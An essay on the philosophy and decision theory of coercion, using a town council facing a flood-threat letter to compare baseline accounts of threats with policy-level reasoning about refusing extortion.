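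Asking whether a demand is fair brings moral judgement into the test, which might be a good thing. But a proposer can threaten without asking for anything unfair. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, borrowed a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He doesn't owe the college money, and his demand may be just, but Zimmerman thinks the proposal is a coercive threat.

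Frankfurt was mainly asking when a person acts freely, not how to sort threats from hazards, and he thought the source of the pressure doesn't affect a person's freedom. In one of his examples, a man at a fork in the road avoids the left-hand path because someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he takes it. In another, natural conditions will start the avalanche. Frankfurt saw no reason to call the man less free in one case than in the other. The council may still have reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they would have to rest on something other than the man's freedom.

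### Lyons and Zimmerman on offers that coerce

Lyons (1975) kept both kinds of baseline in his account of offers that the recipient welcomes but that still seem coercive. On his account, P's offer to trade with Q is coercive if P knows that Q is reasonably reluctant to make the trade, and Q knows that he has a right to get what P is offering from P on easier terms, or that P would have given it to him on easier terms if the chance to trade hadn't come up.

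Lyons describes two proposals that improve on what the victims could expect but offer only what they already had a right to. In the first, someone has owed Q money for so long that Q has given up hope of getting it back, and then agrees to repay it if Q does an unpleasant job. In the second, a dictator abolishes his subjects' civil rights and then gives them back a few at a time in exchange for unpleasant tasks.

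The gang's proposal meets the test, because the town has a right to working sluice gates. The original letter-writer's proposal meets both parts of it, since he would presumably have left the town alone for nothing if he hadn't seen a chance to make money. But the second part seems too broad. Suppose an uncle is about to give his old car to his niece when he realises that she would pay $500 for it. She knows this, and she is reluctant to pay. He has coerced her according to the test as worded, though most people would just call him mean.

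Zimmerman objected to any account with two baselines because it needs two explanations of what is wrong with coercion. Where the moral baseline applies, the coercer violates a right the victim already had, but where the predictive baseline applies there may be no such right, so the wrong must be something else. He thought there should be a single explanation based on freedom, in which the coercer frustrates the victim's desire not to face this choice at all.

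He therefore kept the normal course of events as the baseline in every case and conceded that the slave owner is making a real offer, but he argued that offers can coerce too. An offer is coercive if Q would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point and P is actively preventing Q from having it. The slave would much rather not be a slave, and his owner is stopping him from leaving.

Zimmerman tested the idea on an island with two factories, an example he got from Stephen Stich. The owner of one factory kidnaps Q, leaves him on the beach, and comes back the next day to offer him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. The owner of the other factory finds Q there and makes the same proposal first. Zimmerman argued that both owners exploit Q but only the kidnapper coerces him, because the other owner didn't create Q's situation.

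This is a promising way for the council to look at the gang. Even though broken gates have become normal, the town would strongly prefer working gates and would have them if not for the gang. The contractor passes because he didn't cause the rain, but he would fail if he had secretly knocked down the old barrier to create demand for a new one.

Zimmerman saw that prevention is harder to define than the factory example suggests. He was inclined to say that a man coerces a sick customer if he quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an outrageous price for it. If all the other penicillin in the world had been destroyed by accident, the same price would be exploitative but not coercive. The same reasoning distinguishes a contractor who corners the local cement supply from one whose competitors have gone bankrupt. Zimmerman also thought that intentions matter at least sometimes. He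 compared a prosecutor who brings a serious charge because he can prove it, and later suggests a plea bargain, with one who brings the charge on weak evidence to scare the defendant into a bargain. He thought only the second prosecutor's offer was coercive.

An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article suggested a pair of cases that pose a bigger problem for his account. In one, P steals Q's car, which Q needs to earn a living, and will return it only if Q does a somewhat disagreeable task. In the other, Q had stolen the car from P years before, and P takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases P removes Q from a situation that Q strongly prefers. The only important difference is that the car belongs to P in the second case. Zimmerman admitted that he wasn't sure what to say about it, and suggested that we might have to give up some intuitions if his theory gave the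 best explanation of why coercion is wrong.

### Rights as the baseline

Many philosophers take examples like the stolen car to show that whether a proposal is a threat depends on people's rights. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, gives a pair of cases adapted from Alan Wertheimer. A private pharmacist charges a customer $50, a reasonable price, for medicine he urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is required to dispense the medicine free, demands a $50 bribe for it. Both customers face the same choice and pay the same amount, but only the one who paid the bribe seems entitled to his money back on the grounds of coercion.

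Zimmerman could reply that the corrupt pharmacist is preventing her customer from getting medicine that the state has already bought for him. But the private pharmacist also keeps her medicine behind a counter, and it is hard to explain why only the corrupt one is preventing her customer from getting it without mentioning who has a right to the medicine.

Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the most influential defence of this approach. On his account, P makes a threat if he proposes to leave Q worse off than Q ought to be, which usually means violating Q's rights. P coerces Q only if Q also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The council needs only the first condition, because it wants to know whether the letter is a threat, even if refusing would be easy.

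Wertheimer thought that the choice of baseline depends on why someone is asking whether a proposal is a threat. A court deciding whether a contract is binding may need a different answer from a jury deciding whether to blame someone for a crime. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a third handout from the course, describes three tests that he considered. A statistical test uses what would probably happen without the proposal, a moral test uses what the recipient has a right to, and a phenomenological test uses how the proposal feels to the recipient. The $10,000 rescue is an offer by the statistical test, because the man would otherwise drown, but a threat by the moral test if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him for nothing.

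Even if there is no fact about whether a proposal is a threat, only a choice of baseline, the council can still choose a baseline that suits its purpose. It wants to stop paying people who would have no reason to endanger the town if it never paid, so it can look for the baseline that best identifies them.

On a rights baseline, a threatener can't turn his threat into an offer by making the harm routine, because five years of wrecking the gates doesn't give the gang a right to wreck them. A rights baseline also lets the council comply with the law. If a government inspector says that the town will pay a fair fine unless it maintains its dam, a council that refused to give in whenever someone attached a harm to a demand would have to defy him. On a rights baseline the fine isn't a threat, since the town has no right to neglect the dam without penalty.

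Rights-based accounts do less well with people who threaten to do things they are entitled to do. Suppose a former clerk demands $50,000 from a councillor for not telling the police that the councillor stole from the flood fund. The clerk has a right to report the crime, so on a plain rights baseline he is making an offer. According to Kiener, some defenders of rights-based accounts respond that a proposal can also be illegitimate because the threatened act has no proper connection with the demand. That seems right about the clerk, but it requires a further theory of which connections are proper. Garnett adds the case of a man who tells a woman deeply in love with him that he will leave her unless she cuts her ties with her religious community. He is free to leave, but many people would say that he is coercing her.

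The more theoretical complaint is that rights-based definitions are circular. People usually object to a proposal because it is coercive. If "P coerces Q" already means that P proposes to violate Q's rights, then calling a proposal coercive can't explain why it is wrong. Zimmerman argued this using a dispute about wages. Nozick held that a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation chooses freely so long as everyone else has acted within their rights. But the critics of capitalism he was answering thought the wage bargain was wrong because it was coercive. On Nozick's definition, they would have to show that the arrangement was unjust before they could call it coercive, so calling it coercive would add nothing to their case.

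Garnett accepts that this has some merit. He proposes that "coercion" refers both to a kind of wrong that depends on rights and to the bad position of being subject to someone else's will. He thinks the rights-based account is broadly correct for the first, but that the second needs its own analysis.

The objection matters little to the council, which needs to sort its post, not prove that the letter-writer is acting wrongly, and can do so with any definition it can apply. The circularity would matter in practice only if the council had to know whether something was a threat before it could tell whose rights were at stake, and in most cases it can look up the law on flooding other people's houses.

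### Six cases compared

The disagreements are easier to see when the details of the cases below are fixed. The robber will shoot unless the victim hands over a wallet. The slave owner example is Nozick's. The passer-by didn't push the drowning man in, and strangers there rarely rescue anyone for free. The neighbour has played the drums every evening for years because he enjoys it, and he will stop for $10. The lender will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying, as the contract allows. The rock is about to fall by itself, and someone shouts.

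| Case | Expected course of events alone | Nozick | Subtracting the proposer | Lyons | Zimmerman | Wertheimer's moral test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | Threat | Threat | Threat | Coercive | Threat | Threat |
| Beaten slave | Offer | Threat | Threat | Coercive | Coercive offer | Threat |
| Rescue for $10,000 | Offer | Threat if he owes the rescue | Offer, unless the price is unfair | Coercive if he owes the rescue | Offer | Threat if he owes the rescue |
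| Quiet for $10 | Offer | Threat if he owes quiet | Threat | Coercive if he owes quiet | Offer | Threat if he owes quiet |
| Lender | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not coercive | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| Falling rock | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning |

Some of these entries involve interpretation. The offers from the passer-by and the neighbour aren't coercive on Zimmerman's account, because the passer-by did nothing to put the man in the water and the neighbour doesn't drum in order to get paid. If the passer-by had known that the man couldn't swim and had taken the life jacket out of his boat, Zimmerman would call the rescue offer coercive. The lender doesn't count as making a threat in Nozick's column because repossession is both the normal and the permitted result of not paying. He doesn't count as making one in the subtraction column because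 the borrower wouldn't have had the house without him.

The accounts agree about the robber, the lender and the rock, which are probably the most common kinds of case. The beaten slave is a serious problem only if you consider nothing besides the expected course of events. The accounts disagree mainly about the rescue and the drums. Some answers contain an "if" because people disagree about whether a passer-by must save a stranger for nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, if refusing an easy rescue doesn't violate anyone's rights, then a rights baseline allows the passer-by to charge whatever he likes without making a threat.

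The drumming example shows that the details of an unpleasant habit reveal little about its purpose. Gorr was willing to say that a person who will give up a habit that someone else strongly dislikes, in return for money, is coercing them. That seems harsh on a man who simply likes drumming. But if word gets around that someone on the street pays $10 for quiet, other neighbours may start drumming to get the money, and their drumming will sound the same as his.

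### What an agent would have to know

A predictive baseline is easier to apply to floods than to people. An agent that gives rare disasters heavy weight already makes forecasts, and the council can forecast floods from river records. To apply the baseline to a person, the council has to predict what he would do if he had never made the proposal, and he can influence that prediction by wrecking some gates or sounding as if he hates the town. A subtraction baseline, which imagines the world without the proposer, removes some of this problem, but the council then has to work out what that world would be like. This is simple if the proposer is a stranger who sent a letter, and quite hard if it is an employer, a bank or a neighbouring town that has been part of the council's affairs for a century.

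To apply Zimmerman's account, the council has to find out who caused its predicament, whether a better situation was feasible, and perhaps what the proposer intended. Investigators can often establish who caused it, for instance from fingerprints on a sluice gate, but it is harder to establish what someone would otherwise have planned. The account is difficult to apply when the danger hasn't happened yet and the only evidence is a letter.

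A rights baseline requires the least prediction from the council and is the hardest to manipulate through bad behaviour, but it needs a theory of who owes what to whom. For a town, the law supplies much of this theory. It covers burglary, sabotage and mortgages well, but is less help with blackmail and rescue. An agent that deals with people under several legal systems, or under none, will need its own principles. People who make threats can also dispute who has which rights, and some will do so sincerely.

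Suppose an upstream town owns a reservoir. For decades it has held back water in wet springs, which happens to protect the council's town, though no treaty requires it. Now it asks for $50,000 a year to continue. If the baseline is the usual course of events, as it is for Zimmerman, this is a threat, because the upstream town normally holds the water back. If the baseline is what would happen without the upstream town and its reservoir, the proposal is an offer, because the river would flood. If the baseline is what the council's town has a right to, the answer depends on a water law that may never have been tested.

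The council would probably learn more by asking why the upstream town wants the money. The town may be losing water that it could sell, which would give it a reason to release the water whatever the council does. Or it may have no use for the water and have noticed that the council worries a lot about floods. Decades of river records won't distinguish these possibilities, because the town had never asked for anything until now.

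## Can threats be told from hazards by asking whether the harm depends on how the agent responds?

The upstream town's motive matters because it determines what the town would do if it were certain the council would never pay. If the town would still release the water, the council faces something close to a natural flood. If not, the danger exists only because the town expects the council to give in. A harm is *response-dependent* when whether it happens depends on what others expect the agent to do about it. The letter-writer's flood is almost certainly response-dependent, unlike heavy rain.

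*Implicit extortion*, a post on LessWrong, is about attackers who punish a target whenever it fails to do what they want, without announcing a demand. One reader thought an agent could treat rain as a threat to soak anyone without an umbrella, and reason about rain and extortion in the same way. Someone replied that people make threats because they expect the target to change its behaviour, while rain falls whether or not anyone would respond by carrying an umbrella.

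The thread also contains a way to tell extortion from trade. Other people's expectation that you will pay leaves you worse off with extorters and better off with trading partners. The reader with the umbrella objected that in both cases people pay only because they think paying beats not paying, and listed some examples to sort: a seller who wants $5 for a hamburger, someone who will put a lock on your storage unit unless you pay him $60, and a café that may take a little less care over your latte if you don't tip every day.

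The first two cases are easy to tell apart by the effects of reputation. A customer known for buying hamburgers attracts people willing to make them for him, which he wants, while a person known for paying to keep locks off his storage unit attracts more people who threaten to lock it. The café case could go either way. A barista might be careless out of annoyance, which the customer can't prevent by being stubborn, or in order to teach him to tip.

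Paying can therefore be the best choice every time and still be a bad policy. *Implicit extortion* gives the example of someone who asks for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack on any day the money doesn't arrive. The target does better each day by paying, but it would do better still if nobody expected it to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the same point about a single payment. Giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000, because other people learn that threats work. Successful bargaining, by contrast, mostly attracts more people who want to trade.

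### Comparing two policies

The council can turn this into a sum. A *policy* is a standing way of responding to a whole class of situations, so the council compares paying every such letter with refusing every such letter. Let *Y* be the number of threats a year that a town receives if people know it yields, and *R* the number if people know it refuses. Each letter demands *D*, and the council counts a refused one as a loss of *w(p)* × *L*, as before. In an average year, yielding costs *Y* × *D* and refusing costs *R* × *w(p)* × *L*, so refusing is the better policy when

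*R*/*Y* < *D* / (*w(p)* × *L*).

The left-hand side is the fraction of threats that would still arrive if the town refused, and the right-hand side is the demand as a fraction of the extraction price.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent known to yield gets 20 letters a year and one known to refuse gets one every two years, so *Y* is 20 and *R* is 0.5. Refusing may not actually reduce letters this much. With the original demand of $50,000, yielding costs $1 million a year. Under expected value, each refused letter costs $100,000, so refusing costs $50,000 a year.

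| Weight on the flood | Cost of one refused letter | Yearly cost of refusing | Yearly cost of yielding | Refusing wins if *R*/*Y* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | $100,000 | $50,000 | $1 million | 1/2 |
| 10 × *p* | $1 million | $500,000 | $1 million | 1/20 |
| 20 × *p* | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1/40 |
| 100 × *p* | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million | 1/200 |

In this example *R*/*Y* is 1/40. The council can overweight floods by a factor of ten and still prefer to refuse. At a factor of 20 the two policies tie, and at 100 it should pay every letter. Maximin is far worse. With a weight of 1, refusing is better only if it cuts the letters from 20 a year to fewer than one in a thousand years. Under strict maximin the council would pay even then, because a letter might still come.

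Adding up the letters one at a time is a simplification, since some rules weight the whole year's prospects together. If the weight is the square root of the probability, a refused letter costs $10 million, as in the last row. Half a letter a year means a yearly flood risk of 1 in 20,000, which costs about $7.1 million under that rule, rather than the $5 million found by adding up letters separately. The difference makes heavy weighting look slightly worse here.

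For a hazard, *R* equals *Y*. The river floods as often in a town that never builds barriers as in one that always does. The condition for refusing becomes *D* > *w(p)* × *L*, which tests whether a barrier costs more than it is worth. The council can apply the same formula, with the same weight on disasters, to the flood and the letter and still get different answers.

*Y* and *R* have to count the dangers the town faces, not the visits from barrier salesmen. A town that buys barriers probably attracts more salesmen, so if *Y* and *R* counted visits, the formula would recommend turning them all away. But refusing a salesman doesn't add a flood, and the town faces danger from the same river however many salesmen come.

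The table keeps the demand at $50,000, but a threatener who knows the council's rule can ask for almost the full extraction price. Then *D* is nearly equal to *w(p)* × *L*, the right-hand side is close to 1, and refusing is better whenever it reduces the number of threats by more than a small amount, whatever the weight is. At a factor of 100, letters that each demanded close to $10 million would cost a yielding town about $200 million a year, compared with $5 million for refusing.

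A cleverer threatener would ask for less. A council that compares policies will still pay any demand below (*R*/*Y*) × *w(p)* × *L*, because refusing is better only when *D* is above that amount. In the example, the limit is $2,500 under expected value and $250,000 at a factor of 100. Comparing policies therefore cuts the largest demand the council will pay to a fortieth of what it was, but a council that gives floods that much weight could still lose nearly $5 million a year to smaller demands.

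### Would they do it anyway?

The council can't observe *R* and *Y* when it opens a letter, so it needs a question it can ask about a single case. One possible question comes from law. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, tries to explain why American courts sometimes condemn a threat to do something lawful and sometimes allow it. Elhauge calls a threat *contrived* if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. If the act would have happened anyway, the statement is an *uncontrived warning*.

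The difference lies in how the threatener ranks three outcomes. Suppose the upstream town earns nothing by holding back its water for free, $30,000 by releasing it to a power station, and $50,000 if the council pays it to hold the water back. It likes being paid best, but it would rather release the water than hold it for free. If the council ignores the request, the flood comes, so the request is a warning, and both towns benefit from the chance to make a deal. Now suppose there is no power station, and opening the gates costs the town $5,000. It still likes being paid best, but it would rather hold the water for free than release it. Its threat is contrived, and there would be no flood if it had no hope of payment.

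Elhauge argues that a rule against enforcing deals made under contrived threats is good even for people who might make such threats. If a change to a contract benefits one side more than it hurts the other, the side that gains can pay for it without making a threat. If the change does more harm than good, enforcing it would lead both sides to expect such threats when they sign, and so to invest less in the deal. A ban on warnings, by contrast, would only mean that the harm came without notice.

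The test settles a case Nozick found awkward, in which an employer really would rather close his business than deal with a union and says so hoping to influence the vote. Elhauge looks only at what would have happened in a world without threats, so the employer is giving a warning, whatever his wording or reason for speaking. Purpose matters only as evidence of what would have happened, because someone whose only reason to carry out an act is to influence the target probably wouldn't have done it otherwise.

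The council could easily confuse a threat's credibility with whether it is contrived. Someone who makes a contrived threat may be certain to carry it out, because backing down would ruin his reputation. He may also carry it out in stages, like the loan shark in Elhauge's example who cuts off one finger at a time. Each finger is worth nothing to the loan shark, but cutting it off persuades the customer that he will take the next. If the police tell the council that the letter-writer is definitely serious, the council should raise *p*, but it has learned nothing about whether his threat is contrived.

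Many real cases mix a threat with a hazard. In *Wolf v. Marlton*, a divorcing couple who wanted to get out of buying a house threatened to go through with the purchase and resell to someone whose presence would lower the value of the seller's other plots. They might have sold to such a person anyway, because he bid the most. Elhauge counts a threat as contrived if it overstates the odds, and as a warning if it states them accurately. This suggests the council could split a harm into a hazard and a threat. Suppose the upstream town would spill water in 30% of wet springs anyway, each spill does $200,000 of damage, and the town now threatens to spill for certain this spring. The hazard accounts for $60,000 of the expected damage and the threat for the other $140,000. The council could reasonably pay up to $60,000 for the hazard and nothing for the threat.

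The size of the demand can matter too. Elhauge discusses a supplier of metal castings that, after its costs rise, refuses to deliver unless the price goes up from 50 cents to 75. Rivals facing the same costs charge 55 cents, though with a delay of several months. A refusal to deliver at 50 cents may be a sincere warning, but the refusal to deliver at anything under 75 is contrived. Similarly, the upstream town with a power station would settle for a little over $30,000, so its claim that it will release the water unless it is paid at least $50,000 is partly bluff.

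The two tests usually agree. If the author would act anyway, refusing can't make the harm rarer, so *R* equals *Y*. If the act would be pointless without the hope of payment, *R* could be much lower than *Y*. The tests can differ when other people are watching. A gang that threatens 50 towns may flood the first one to refuse in order to frighten the other 49. The threat is contrived, because the gang would flood nobody if it couldn't threaten anyone, but refusing might not protect one small town.

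### Threats as moves in a game

Both tests depend on what would have happened without the threat. A philosopher of language might start instead from what making a threat does. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* treats threatening as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like promising or giving an order, and uses game theory to describe it.

In Schiller's example, Biggs can take the last slice of pizza, which is worth 5 to him, or leave it, which is worth 0. If he leaves it, Wedge gets a slice worth 3 to her. As things stand, Biggs should take it. Wedge then says that she will punch him if he does. If he believes her, he thinks he is playing a different game, in which taking the slice gives him −10, so he leaves it. On Schiller's account, a threatener aims to make the other player accept a move into a game like this one. A warning also changes how the hearer sees the game, but by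 informing him about the game he is already in.

This fits response-dependence well in simple cases. Before Wedge speaks, no punch is in store for Biggs, and she creates the danger to change what he does. Schiller acknowledges that other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a person on a rope bridge sees someone step on from the other side and calls out that the bridge will break. This is plainly a warning. In the sinister version, the person calls out "If you cross I'll push you!" and sincerely believes this is already true. Schiller notes that the speaker, unlike the rotten rope, still has a decision to make after the other person steps on. When Schiller informally asked people whether a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" was a threat or a warning, opinions were mixed.

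Response-dependence gives a clearer answer about the sign. The landowner may have decided years ago to shoot trespassers, so that the sign only states a settled fact. But he made that decision to keep people out, and if he were sure that nothing would deter them, he might well put up a fence instead. His practice of shooting trespassers is therefore response-dependent, even if the sign only informs people of it.

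Schiller's account is more useful to the council for its catalogue of the forms threats take. In some, the speaker states both the harm and the demand. In others, the speaker states only the harm and leaves the listener to work out how to avoid it. In covert threats, the speaker hints at a harm without saying who will cause it. For example, a man who doesn't want his companion to leave lunch for a meeting with a lawyer toys with a bottle of vinegar and tells him to be careful getting up. A letter observing that it would be a pity if the sluice gates failed this spring would be a threat of this type. A filter that looked only for "pay or else" would miss it, but the council could still ask whether the gates would be in danger if it were known never to pay.

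### The lender, the drummer and the other cases

The six cases from the comparison of baselines come out as follows.

| Case | Does a name for refusing make the harm rarer? | Would the author do it anyway? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | Yes, if robbers know of it | No | Threat |
| Beaten slave | No | Yes | Offer |
| Rescue for $10,000 | No, unless the passer-by would help for nothing | Yes, he would usually walk on | Offer |
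| Quiet for $10 | No | Yes | Offer |
| Lender | Yes, but the refuser gets no loan | Yes | Not a threat |
| Falling rock | No | Nobody causes it | Warning |

The lender is the hardest case for the first test. A borrower known for ignoring the risk of repossession will never have a house repossessed, because no bank will lend to him. If the council looked only at how often the harm happens, it would class mortgages with extortion. To avoid this, it has to count all the effects of the reputation. Suppose living in the house is worth $15,000 a year to the borrower and the mortgage costs him $12,000. If he is known for ignoring the risk, he avoids repossession but misses out on a net gain of $3,000 a year. He is better off with a reputation for paying, so the mortgage counts as trade.

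The lender case is easy to settle with the second test. The bank would repossess the house even if it had no hope of frightening anyone into paying, because it can sell the house and recover its money. The loan shark can't recover his money by taking a finger. But he wouldn't lend to a person known to be unmoved by the loss of fingers, so someone who badly needed the money might be better off, by the first test, as a known payer. The second test gives the more natural answer in this case.

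The drummer who enjoys drumming would carry on whatever his neighbours' reputation for paying, so his proposal to stop for $10 is an offer. If the noise does $15 of harm to the street each evening, the street should pay him. But suppose four other neighbours take up drumming for the money. Paying all five now costs the street $50 an evening. If it refused everyone, the four would stop and the original drummer would do $15 of harm. *R*/*Y* is 1/5, which is below 10/15, so a street that can't tell the drummers apart should refuse them all, including the one who would drum anyway. If it could tell them apart, it would pay him $10 and ignore the rest. Whether the harm depends on the agent's response must therefore be judged across all the cases the agent treats alike, and an agent that can distinguish cases more finely can make more worthwhile deals.

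The beaten slave is a similar case. By both tests his owner is making an offer, which means only that this slave can't make the beatings rarer by refusing. It doesn't excuse the owner. If other owners heard that slaves would do extra work to escape a beating, some might start beating theirs to get that work, and those beatings would be response-dependent.

A reader of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post on the same problem, gave the example of nineteenth-century railway companies that put deliberately uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that people would buy second-class tickets. Both tests classify the benches as a threat. The companies wouldn't have chosen them if discomfort had no effect on which tickets passengers bought, and if the public had never paid to avoid them, it would probably have got better ones. However, a single passenger has no reputation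 with the railway, so for that passenger *R* equals *Y* and the bench is effectively a natural hazard, which makes it sensible to buy the better ticket if the bench hurts enough.

### Which counterfactual?

The question "What would have happened if the agent couldn't be moved?" can mean several things. Elhauge imagines that the threatener can't communicate a threat. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* imagined that the other party didn't think the agent responded to incentives at all. In the policy comparison, the agent has a reputation for refusing a certain class of demands.

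Another participant objected to the commenter's version because an agent incapable of responding to incentives isn't well defined, and asked whether it would respond to, say, a random number generator instead. Such an agent wouldn't buy hamburgers or run from fires, and nobody can say much about how people would treat it. The policy version avoids this problem by changing only one of the agent's habits. But the class of demands it covers has to be described before the agent can gain a reputation for the policy, and "demands backed by threats" would be a circular description. The council would need a description it can check, such as "requests for money from people who say they could damage our flood defences".

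In the same thread, a reader imagined someone who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone. The reader thought this was still blackmail. By Elhauge's test it is a warning, since the man would blow up the car anyway, and an owner with a $30,000 car benefits from the chance to pay. Under the policy comparison it may still be a threat, because someone who enjoys explosions probably also enjoys $10,000 and may choose owners who are known to pay. Which car he targets could then depend on how owners respond, even though his taste for blowing up cars does not.

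If agents pay sincere sadists and refuse everyone else, people who make threats have a reason to become sadists, so that their threats look like offers. The commenter who proposed the test about incentives recognized this, and answered that such people wouldn't have changed themselves if they hadn't expected the agent to respond. Elhauge similarly notes that a threatener can fake anger, or work himself into a real rage because rage makes him believable. The test in contract law is therefore whether the threatened act has an objective reason behind it or brings a concrete benefit, though this sometimes misjudges a person who is honestly furious.

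These answers move the counterfactual further back, to before the sadist changed himself or the angry man worked himself up. This is right for the gang at the sluice gates, because the council needs to know whether the gang would ever have started if towns never paid. But there is no obvious place to stop. Almost anyone's temper has some history of other people giving way to it, so a council that went back far enough could class nearly every unpleasant person as a threatener.

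### Estimating *Y* and *R*

A town has one reputation at a time, so it can never observe both numbers. It can compare other towns, but the ones that yield may also be richer or have worse locks, and receive more letters for those reasons.

Reputation also deters only those who know about it. Suppose a fraction *k* of would-be threateners know how the council responds and all of them leave a refuser alone, while the rest write regardless. Then *R* is (1 − *k*) × *Y*. If the demand is $50,000 and the council maximizes expected value, refusing is better when more than half of them know. If the council weights disasters ten times as heavily, more than 95% have to know, and at a hundred times, more than 99.5%. At such heavy weights, the council would need a very precise estimate of what criminals know about it to justify refusing.

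The council must also recognise that a danger belongs in the class, which attackers try to prevent by disguising their threats as natural hazards. *Implicit extortion* describes a company that faces a wave of public anger every time it changes its product. A rival may be organising smear campaigns to stop the changes, or customers may simply hate them. The company's records look the same either way, and if it doesn't suspect the rival, it has no reason to ask how the anger would change if the company were known for ignoring it.

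Some participants in that thread thought the underlying fault was that simple learning programs don't distinguish agents from the rest of their environment, so they treat rain from clouds and water balloons from a boy called Calvin alike. The reply was that "agent" isn't a natural kind, since everything is atoms, and that the real fault is failing to foresee that some behaviour leads to extortion. Response-dependence partly supports this reply. A bear that has learned to charge at campers because they drop their food has no plan to extort anyone, but campers who never drop food will, in time, face fewer charging bears. Still, as another participant pointed out, concepts like "agent" and "extortion" are very useful because the full calculation may be too hard outside toy problems. Asking whether a person is behind a danger is an easy first step towards estimating *R*.

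### Does a default come back in?

Attempts to separate extortion from trade have tended to rely on a default. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes both extortion and brinkmanship as demands backed by threats, to hurt the target in the first case and to blow up a deal in the second. It sees little difference between extortion and trade offers apart from the "default point". *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls the default option vague, and suggests it might mean what each party would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. The whole dispute can be over which default to use. A reader of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* remarked that when firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people.

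The post that the reader was answering suggests that "blackmail" may be a label, rather than a simple property of a situation, which a person's mind applies after working out, by means the person can't inspect, that cooperating would be a mistake. If so, the advice never to respond to blackmail can be followed only after the difficult judgment, whether to cooperate, has been made. The policy comparison makes that judgment explicit by comparing the results of one reputation with those of another, without relying on what normally happens or who owes what to whom. In the firefighters' case, the city would estimate how often it would face strikes if it were known to hold out, and how much worse its fire service would be if nobody wanted to work for it.

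Rights matter again when the harm is a penalty, such as the inspector's fine for neglecting the dam. If inspectors eventually give up on towns that ignore them, a known refuser gets fewer fines and saves the cost of maintenance, so the policy comparison favors defiance, as it does with the letter. If the state responds to defiance with larger fines, the comparison favors paying. Neither result depends on whether the fine is fair. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises a similar difficulty with laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. These laws are technically extortion if a selfish person wouldn't otherwise help, but most people are better off with them. A council that accepts this reasoning has to ask what would happen if every town ignored its inspectors, including towns with dams upstream of its own.

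## If the harm and its odds are the same, why should it matter whether a person is behind it?

Under the policy comparison, the council can build its flood barrier and throw away the letter, although the flood and its odds are the same in both cases. A resident might find this hard to accept, since drowning is just as bad whether a saboteur opened a sluice gate or it rained too much.

Decision theory seems to support the resident's view, because its standard rules rank two options equally if they offer the same chances of the same outcomes.

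Suppose an engineer tells the council that one of its sluice gates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year because of rust, and the council agrees to spend $50,000 on a repair. The next day he corrects himself. The gate is sound, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a man will open it unless the council pays him $40,000. The council refuses to pay. The people who live below the gate are in as much danger as they seemed to be the day before, and the council could remove that danger for $10,000 less.

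The council is less inconsistent than it looks. It can value their lives equally in both cases, and it would still spend $50,000 on a guard or a better lock if that would stop the man. It refuses only to pay the person who would cause the flood. But if no guard or lock would work, paying him is the only remedy left, and the council needs a reason to rule it out.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

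One reply accepts the principle but denies that the gambles are the same. If the council is choosing how to respond to every letter of this kind, it is choosing between the two reputations compared earlier, and a town known to refuse gets fewer letters. Its reputation doesn't affect how fast its gates rust, so the same rule can favor repairing the gates and refusing the letters.

This reply has the advantage of needing no addition to decision theory, but it runs into trouble when a letter arrives anyway. The council's reputation has failed to deter this writer, and if his letter is judged alone, paying is better by $50,000 in expectation. Counting the effect on later letters might reverse that. If word of the payment would bring two more demands of $50,000, paying would cost $150,000 in all and refusing would be better. But if the police report that this writer has a key to the gate and has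 already flooded another town, so that the odds are 1 in 2, the expected loss from refusing rises to $500 million. It would take about 10,000 further demands to outweigh that.

A council that sticks to its policy lets the disaster happen, even though paying would probably have prevented it and refusing can no longer deter the man who causes it. The council can reply that it accepted this possibility when it chose the policy, and that the policy also deterred other threats, but it can't claim that refusing is the better gamble now. If it pays when the odds reach 1 in 2, its real policy is to refuse only unlikely threats, and a threatener who learns this will try to make his evidence more convincing. Whether threateners would believe that the council will keep to the stricter policy is a separate problem of commitment.

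Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, describes how the movements led by Gandhi and King responded to threats. When a large, disciplined group acts as if it doesn't care about punishment, threatening it can become pointless. Anderson adds that such movements often suffer greatly before their opponents give up, and that piecemeal resistance is unlikely to achieve much against someone able and willing to carry out threats.

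The people who marched had at least chosen to take the risk. But the letter-writer could instead threaten to flood a village outside the town's boundary, where nobody elected the council or agreed to its policy. Whether refusing is good for the village depends on how reliably payment prevents the flood, as the earlier illustrative figures show.

| | Town known to pay | Town known to refuse |
|---|---|---|
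| Letters a year | 20 | 0.5 |
| Payments a year | $1 million | None |
| Yearly risk to the village if payment always works | None | 1 in 20,000 |
| Yearly risk if 1 in 100,000 paid writers floods it anyway | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

If payment always works, the town saves $1 million a year by refusing and the village bears the risk. The two gambles differ, but the council prefers the one that is worse for the village. The village is safer when the town refuses only if writers who have been paid cause floods more often than 1 time in 400,000. The council could also spend some of its savings on the village's flood defences until the total risk there was lower than before. If neither condition holds, the policy protects the town's budget by putting people who had no say in it at greater risk.

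### Counting coercion as a cost

The council might instead say that the outcomes differ. Paying either the contractor or the letter-writer leaves it $50,000 poorer, but paying the letter-writer also means it has let someone push it around.

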